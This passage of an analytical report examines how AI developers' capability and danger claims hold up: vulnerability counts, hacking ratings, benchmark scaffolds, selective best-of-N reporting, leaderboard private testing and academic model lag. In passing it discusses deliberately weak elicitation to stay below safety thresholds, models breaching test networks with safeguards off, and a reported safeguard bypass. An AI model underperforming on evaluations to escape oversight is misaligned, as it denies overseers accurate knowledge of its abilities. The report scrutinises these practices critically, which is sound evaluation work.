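| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 of the full 37,966 findings as marked fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he wrote that the project's thin evidence had made him wonder whether it was an "overhyped marketing campaign". Garrity had noticed the mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard before, in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421.

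The comparison with 37,966 is misleading, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. By Anthropic's own count, about 12% of the flaws it had reported were patched, and patches take time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) blames the backlog on a shortage of people to check the findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the public figures cover only open-source software, so they leave out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco fixed in their own products. A low number of fixes therefore reflects how fast people can check and repair software more than what the model can find.

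VulnCheck also tracked 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since the project was meant to fix them before attackers could use them. VulnCheck sells information on which flaws customers should worry about, so it has a commercial interest in this argument too.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the same ratio held for all findings, the maintainers would count about 560 serious flaws for every 1,000 that Claude did. Claude may judge severity better than earlier models, as Epoch AI thought, and still overstate it. Anthropic's announcement had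 emphasised severe flaws, so this gap is the clearest sign of overclaiming in the case, although the findings with both ratings may not be typical.

The figure for real flaws also has limits. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer might decline to fix. The firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and the project prioritized those that seemed most serious. Reports that nobody had checked beforehand did much worse at curl. Its maintainers decided that 19 of 34 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Few programs have been scrutinized as much as curl, so that result may not be typical either.

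Anthropic's claim of thousands of real flaws has therefore held up, at least for its models as a group. The figure of "tens of thousands" so far describes only unreviewed candidates. The claim of a leap in exploiting flaws has good outside support, but nobody has shown how large the leap in finding them was.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. If this claim had been mainly advertising, independent tests should have shown weaker hacking ability than OpenAI reported.

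The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer. The institute judged that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

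The test had limits. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, so OpenAI may have known the results when it announced the rating.

The security firm Irregular found a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on Irregular's hard challenges with real software and hardware rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. OpenAI may still have gained publicity from its rating, but that doesn't show the rating was wrong.

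### Reasons to report less

By then, developers had seen that a reputation for danger could lead the government to restrict a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company had to switch off all access. The department ended the restriction on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

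These events went against what regulatory capture would predict. The administration's later framework for advanced models is officially voluntary, though Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, including advanced Chinese ones. The burden therefore falls on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI but not on some of their rivals. A company might have hoped for friendlier rules and miscalculated, but after June no developer could assume that warnings would bring only benefits.

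A lower test score may not have protected Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the June order as arbitrary. Amazon had apparently reported a way around the model's safeguards, and the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. An order made this way gives developers little reason to aim for a particular score, but plenty of reason to keep alarming results quiet and to be careful about which outsiders get access.

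Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* warns that if a rule applies above a certain amount of training computation, a developer can plan its training to stay below that amount and add abilities afterwards by cheaper methods. A developer could similarly stay below a threshold based on test results, for example by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities during testing.

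Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Large penalties give developers a reason to attract less attention. But the Commission's power to evaluate models also gives them a reason not to understate what a model can do, because an official tester is now more likely to find out.

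No public evidence shows that any developer has understated a model's danger to avoid regulation. In the most visible cases since June, a developer reported danger openly. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" months after government pressure had limited the release of GPT-5.6, and it publicly described its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

This is less reassuring than it may seem, because understatement is hard to detect. A developer could submit an early version of a model for testing, as happened with Mythos Preview (not necessarily for strategic reasons), and every published score would still be accurate. Checking models with very high ratings would not help, since their developers have already admitted the danger. A better check would be for outsiders to test models rated just below a threshold, using the released version and strong elicitation, and see whether they often score above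 it.

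## How developers' own tests produce headline scores

The choices that could hide a dangerous ability in a safety test can also raise an ordinary benchmark score. When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table of scores from its own tests. Its staff decide which benchmarks to run, how to set up the model, how many attempts to count and which competitors to show. Each decision can be reasonable and still change the headline score.

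OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a useful example because OpenAI explained many of its choices in footnotes and an outside organisation tested the same model on one of the benchmarks.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows. A company can make its model look better by leaving out tests on which the model did badly, and readers can't tell which ones it dropped. OpenAI did include some tests on which Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, including Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%) and a broad index of AI ability (61.2 to 65.7). However, the opening paragraph mentions only tests that Astra had solved completely or almost completely.

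Eight of the rows are labelled internal, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. But a private test can protect against leaked answers. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have already seen the flaws, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

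The choice of tests also affects independent rankings. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 164 on a software version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra came first on the overall Epoch index. The broad index in OpenAI's table comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which reported six days after the launch that Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied. Between the launch and that report, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of its index with harder tasks and more private tests.

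### Scaffold and computing power

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The non-profit that owns it, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran Astra with two scaffolds. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

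| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

OpenAI's table listed 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, but TNW pointed out that only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold (the software around the model). With that scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55, so much of the apparent lead came from the scaffold. The table also gave 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a scaffold built by the chip maker Nvidia.

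OpenAI had defended its scaffold before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on two settings to prevent this, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI's own products use both settings, and any developer can turn them on, so a test without them understates what customers get. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize used a plain scaffold to make a model's shortcomings more visible and comparisons fairer.

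Strong elicitation is a legitimate way to measure what a model can do, provided that users can get the same set-up and the company has not tuned it to the test. It misleads when a company compares its own model at its best with a competitor's model in an ordinary run. (Academic papers often have the opposite problem, weak elicitation.) Even a small advantage can matter. On a coding test called FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid needless test files. OpenAI said that its coding product uses a similar instruction and that it had not optimised this one for the test. Astra's main score was 53.3%, within 0.2 points of two Claude models, so the instruction could easily have affected the order.

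More computing power also usually raises scores. With the standard scaffold, Astra gained 24 points between medium and maximum effort. OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort", so each score is the highest of several results and partly reflects luck. With OpenAI's features, more effort did not reliably improve the ARC-AGI-3 score, and ARC Prize's policy is to do a single run instead of averaging several. Luck therefore probably raised the 99.9% score a little. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that a draft OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed 98.6%. ARC Prize's result at maximum effort was also 98.6%.

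### The number of attempts

On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴). It improved much less than that because it mostly failed again on the tasks it had already failed.

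Readers cannot convert a four-attempt score into a one-attempt score. OpenAI put the one-attempt figures in its table and mentioned the others in the text.

### Where rivals' scores come from

In 13 of the 40 rows, OpenAI showed no model from another company. The other rows rely on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI tested Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, Opus 5 answered instead. Claude's scores on a design test reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic had described, and its scores on an offline test of computer use came from the people who run that test.

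If a company copies a rival's published score, it keeps the set-up the rival chose, which probably suits the rival's model but may differ from the one the company used for its own. If it reruns every model under one set-up, the conditions are equal, but it has little reason to look for the set-up that suits a competitor best. The set-up includes the format of the prompt, which Lambert (2026) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* can cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

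In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) audited 40 technical reports on open-weight (downloadable) language models, chosen at random from 64 eligible reports linked in a popular software library, with each year represented in proportion to its share of the 64. In 8 of the 40, the developers reran the competing models under the same set-up. In 22 they took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and in 8 they included a test by a third party. Developers also made 73 claims that a new design or training method was an advance, but backed only 19 with a controlled comparison, so the reason a model beats its rivals can remain unclear.

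Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that the quotations existed. No person has checked the coding yet, but the first two models agreed fairly well on where comparison scores came from. The sample leaves out closed models such as Astra and open models with no linked paper, so the counts may not apply to them.

Scores can also change after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that Fable 5.1's reported score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI later restored the original figure. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the initial ten-point drop amounts to four problems. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test also changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Other edits helped competitors. For example, the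 scores of two Claude models on HealthBench Professional rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have a few points of noise and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI had not stated how many questions were in its test of false statements. Without a record of what changed and why, readers cannot tell whether a company was correcting its results or trying to get a higher score.

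### The arithmetic of picking the best

Companies often finish development with several candidate versions of a model. Suppose that N versions are equally good, and that each one's test score equals its true value plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all of them stay below x·s is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one does. The highest score then exceeds the true value by an average of c(N)·s, where

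c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

and φ is the density of the normal distribution. Some values are:

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 27 | 2.00s |
| 50 | 2.25s |

Lambert cites a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 percentage points for most tests of this kind when the set-up stays the same. The best of ten equally good versions would then score about 0.4 to 2.3 points too high. Most of this inflation comes from the first few versions, and going from 10 to 50 versions adds only another 0.7 standard deviations.

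Versions of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so the excess shrinks to c(N)·s·√(1 − ρ), which is half as large when ρ = 0.75. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how large a model's lead over a rival must be to count as statistically significant. In their scenarios, 27 related versions require the same lead as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

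If the versions differ in quality, the highest scorer is also likely to be better than average. Let t be the standard deviation of their true scores and s the standard deviation of the measurement errors. If the errors are independent, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is t²/(s² + t²), or half when t equals s. Testing many versions and releasing the best is therefore sensible. The bias comes from publishing the score the company used to choose the winner, and a fresh test of that version removes it.

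### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. In the same period, they found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

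The paper is less clear about how much this helped. In a simulation, the best score rose with the number of versions, but the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena, which operates the site, objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new users vote.

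Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They do, but this kind of noise is what inflates the score when a developer picks the best of several versions. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error of each score, s, is about 11 points, so noise alone would add around 17 points to the best score of 10 versions and 22 to the best of 27. This is much closer to Arena's estimate than to 100 points. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

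Small gains can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 of the gaps were not statistically significant, even before allowing for hidden selection.

Arena first answered that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that this did not address the main problem, since a company can still use the scores to choose which version to release. Arena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as it had capacity for. Arena later said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the score would be labeled provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This helps, but if those votes are pooled with 2,000 earlier ones, roughly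 half of the bias remains.

Singh and colleagues disclose their interest in the matter: several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to users less often than its rivals. Arena has its own reputation to protect. The count of 27 versions does not depend on either side's estimate of the effect.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version tuned for conversation, which was not quite the same as the one Meta had released. Users who tried the public version wondered why it ranked so high. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them. A new vote on the tuned version would not have fixed the problem, because people could not download that version.

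### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, ran its own test of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%.

OpenAI and Epoch AI tested the model differently. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the higher score came from "aggressive" use of computing power while the model was answering (Dataconomy, 2025). The version OpenAI tested had more computing power than the one it released. Epoch AI also used an updated set of problems and probably a different scaffold. The higher score became the headline, although OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's (BusinessGhana).

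A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported a score of over 32% when the model had a programming tool, while Epoch AI found 11% using its own scaffold. Epoch AI suggested the same explanations and said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

The benchmark's funding added to the suspicion. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and answers, except for a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, for which it would get only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it and received that permission shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI had promised not to train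 on the material, but The Decoder reports that the agreement was only verbal.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI used the answers to raise o3's score. Results from a later model, GPT-5 Pro, provide an indirect check. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. GPT-5 Pro therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 11% of those it could, the opposite of what cheating would produce. However, the numbers are small and are not direct evidence about o3.

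*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems in June 2026 because of errors. Models would have lost points they deserved because of some wrong answers in the key, so neither of o3's scores was exact.

Models have since far outperformed o3. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that it also solved the last problem that no AI model had solved before. Epoch AI has moved on to a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). AI systems must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget.

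These later results show that AI can do such mathematics, but they do not confirm that the o3 of December 2024 scored 25%. Epoch AI's run does not refute that figure either, since it tested a different version under different conditions. The figure may well have been true of an internal model with a great deal of computing power, but it was much too high for the o3 that customers received.

In Epoch AI's comparison, developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond generally match independent ones. The benchmark's multiple-choice questions leave less room for a clever scaffold to raise the score than long mathematical problems or puzzle games do. This suggests that developers' scores are most reliable where the set-up matters least, although a few benchmarks are not enough to establish a rule.

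### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside test is only a partial remedy if the company controls what the tester can see or publish. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but under its testing policy it discloses them, and sponsors cannot edit, withhold or delay results. If it tests an unreleased model, ARC Prize must publish the results within 30 days of the model's public release. Board members and staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing its models. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, but the Astra runs in the table above cost about $17,000 to $48,000.

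On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and likened them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

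The company's right to redact is reasonable, because evaluators with this much access will see trade secrets and security details. But the company could also redact the detail that explains a poor result, so it would help if reports marked where text was removed and what kind of information it contained. The agreed scope may matter more, because an evaluator cannot report on a question it had no permission to study. For example, to detect whether a company selected among versions by score, an evaluator would need to see how many versions the company tested and what the rejected ones scored.

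## Why academic tests often use older and weaker models

Very few university researchers will ever have the access that METR's staff have at Anthropic. Most test models that companies sell or release to the public, within the limits of their grants, and their results can go out of date. Suppose a medical school team wants to know whether AI can diagnose rare diseases. The team picks a cheap model, runs each case once without giving the model tools, writes up the results and waits half a year for peer review. Two years later, a hospital committee cites the paper as evidence of what "AI" can do, although few people still use the model. Developers, meanwhile, test their newest models with set-ups that bring out their best performance.

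### Computers and money

Academics write most of the research on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers 34,828 papers accepted between 2022 and 2024, and counts 4,851 papers on foundation models from academia and 1,425 from industry. Most of the papers used open models.

Academic researchers have modest computing equipment. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey in which the typical academic researcher could use four GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for days at a time. One professor's college had no computing cluster, only four graphics cards in a desktop computer. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, add that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey recruited people by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so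 these figures are rough, and they are more than two years old.

Research money has also become more concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile in the latest year, but hardly changed at the 25th. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%.

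GPUs let researchers run open models, but to test a closed model such as Claude they have to pay for every token. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, give the cost of running three models once through several agent benchmarks, as of June 2026:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 | $715 | $1,305 | $2,270 |
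| GPT-5.5 | $760 | $122 | $1,453 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $935 | $297 | $641 |

A single run of a test is often not enough to show how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The same article estimates that a single run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000.

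Researchers can shorten older question-and-answer benchmarks to use 100 to 200 times less computation while still ranking models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction so far is 2 to 3.5 times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but that running it on some models cost thousands of dollars. It concludes that such costs make independent academic benchmarking "prohibitive".

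Cost is a weaker explanation for tests made up of short questions. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the model reads 500 tokens and writes 1,000 for each. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, so the test would cost about $41. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it would cost about 23 cents. Long reasoning could multiply the Opus cost several times, but many grants could still cover it. Some researchers who test old models on short questions probably do so out of habit or convenience, or because they started the project long ago.

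### Models that outsiders cannot test

Money doesn't buy access to internal models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) explains that outside testing before release depends on companies volunteering their models. Some specialist testers told the reporter that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said of the companies that "you have to stay on their good side" because access is voluntary.

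Most university groups have no arrangement to test models before release. For example, they could not have tested the version of o3 behind OpenAI's headline FrontierMath score in December 2024, to confirm the score or look for weaknesses. Even an academic team that always uses the best public model may therefore not be testing the best model that exists.

### How *Frontier Lag* measured the gap

*Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor revised in September 2026, is the broadest study of how far the models in published tests lag behind the frontier. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and found 112,303 candidate papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model then used the titles and abstracts to select 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as answering medical or legal questions, and reported a numerical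 result. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the selection and the labels.

For each paper, they took the most capable model it tested and calculated

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) was the best model available would have a gap of 7.9 points. This measure favors papers that test several models, because one strong model is enough to make the gap small.

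The 12,668 papers with a calculable gap had a median gap of 10.45 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. The middle half of papers had gaps between 1.1 and 16.7 points, and about 17% tested the frontier model itself. By field, the median gap was smallest for scientific reasoning (3.09 points) and largest for education (12.63).

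The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45), about a third as fast as the frontier advanced. Researchers were switching to better models, but more slowly than companies were releasing them. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.6 points in 2023, 2.2 in 2024 and 14.0 from 2025 onwards. Bowman had earlier found a lag of nearly three years.

### How reliable the figure is

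The size of the gap depends on when researchers ran their tests, and most papers don't state this. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, only 18.4% gave a date. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The typical time between submission and publication is roughly 180 days. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year.

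In the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. This is a third of the main figure, perhaps because authors who record the date also take more care to use a recent model. Alternatively, the real delay may often be longer than 180 days, in which case the main figure overstates how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests. The smaller figure uses better dates, but those papers are not typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers.

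Vague model names make the size of the gap more uncertain. In 1,897 of the papers, the main model was identified only as "ChatGPT", which the study treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Choosing the version by test date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01 points. Assuming that everyone used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT lowers it to 2.21. That assumption is probably too generous, because after GPT-4o came out, 46 of the 75 "ChatGPT" papers whose full text named an OpenAI model had used an older one.

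The same problem affects the comparison between journal articles and preprints, which authors post online without waiting for review. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints, but the study assumed the same 180-day delay for both. Authors can post a preprint soon after testing, when the frontier is further ahead than the study assumed, so the true gap for preprints is probably larger. For journals with slow review, it is probably smaller. The real difference between the two groups is therefore probably less than ten points.

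### From the test to the citation

The gap at the time of testing is only part of what separates a cited result from current AI. Let g be that gap, r the number of years from test to publication, and c the number of years from publication to citation. If the frontier keeps rising by 12.5 points a year, the distance when someone cites the paper is

D = g + 12.5 × (r + c).

For a paper with the median gap of 10.45, half a year of review and a citation two years after publication, D is about 42 points. With the smaller gap of 3.52, it is about 35. Either way, 31 of those points come from the time that passes after the test, so using the best available model would reduce D but still leave the result far behind by the time of the citation.

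A reader can allow for the use of an older or weaker model if the paper makes clear what it tested and when. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make claims about a whole class of models (95% interval: 47.3% to 57.9%), and that the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Settings are also hard to find. Among papers that tested models able to reason at length before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether this feature was on.

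### A chain of downgrades on SWE-bench Verified

Older models and weak elicitation can combine. To illustrate this, Gringras and Salahshoor start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, using its maximum reasoning setting. They then apply nine downgrades, each of which keeps a fraction of the previous score:

| Downgrade | Change of model in the comparison | Fraction kept | Score after it |
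|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Cheaper tier | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Weaker scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
| No tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 0.69 | 23.4% |
| Five further downgrades | Estimated from other tests | about 0.42 in total | 9.9% |

The final score of 9.9% is calculated, and nobody measured it with this set-up. The first three fractions come from published results on the benchmark, but in each the model changes along with the setting. For example, the drop from 64.0% to 33.9% may be due partly to the weaker scaffold and partly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet being an older model. The fraction for tools comes from comparing two companies' models on the same scaffold, not from removing tools from one model.

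The estimate of the scaffold's share of the loss is probably too high. Epoch AI's comparisons, which changed only the scaffold, found differences of at most 15% on this benchmark, whereas the chain puts the loss from this step at 47%. Older models may depend more on a good scaffold, so the comparison is not exact.

Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the downgrades act independently. A model without a good scaffold might gain little from extra reasoning, so removing both would lower the score by less than the multiplication implies. The calculation shows how several moderate downgrades could turn a high score into a low one, but it is not an estimate of how much academic papers understate what AI can do.

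### Papers with negative conclusions did not use older models

If old models caused much of the academic pessimism about AI, the models tested in papers with negative conclusions should be further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this prediction on 12,660 papers, using a comparison they had planned before the analysis and allowing for differences between fields, years and journals.

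Contrary to the prediction, the gap between tested models and the frontier was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones (95% interval: 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). The study was large enough to rule out an average difference in the predicted direction of more than 0.20 points, or about six days of progress at the frontier. This is strong evidence against the idea that, across the literature, critics of AI reach their conclusions by testing older models than everyone else.

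Labelling errors could still hide a difference. The language model's labels for positive and negative conclusions agreed with the human coding slightly less than the threshold set in advance, and random mistakes in such labels push the estimated difference towards zero. The result also varied by type of paper. In journals, the models tested in negative papers were 0.90 points further behind the frontier than those in positive papers, while in preprints they were 1.72 points closer to it. There were 14 such analyses, with no correction for the number of tests, so one or two of these differences may be due to chance.

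The comparison also covers only the choice of model. Two papers that tested the same model on the same day would have the same gap, even if one used careful prompts and tools and the other asked a single bare question. Negative papers might therefore use weaker prompts and tools even if they don't test older models.

Gringras and Salahshoor had also planned to include authors' affiliations in this analysis, but the final data did not contain them. The study therefore cannot show whether company researchers test newer models than academics, or whether the two groups reach different conclusions about the same model.

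Testing older models can make a literature out of date without making it more negative. A 2026 paper reporting that GPT-4 "shows promise" as a tutor may understate what current models can do as much as one reporting that GPT-4 fails at another task. Overall, relying on older models probably leads readers to underestimate current AI. Some failures may persist in newer models, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on them, so their study does not show how many conclusions would change.

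### Slow research or a choice of old models

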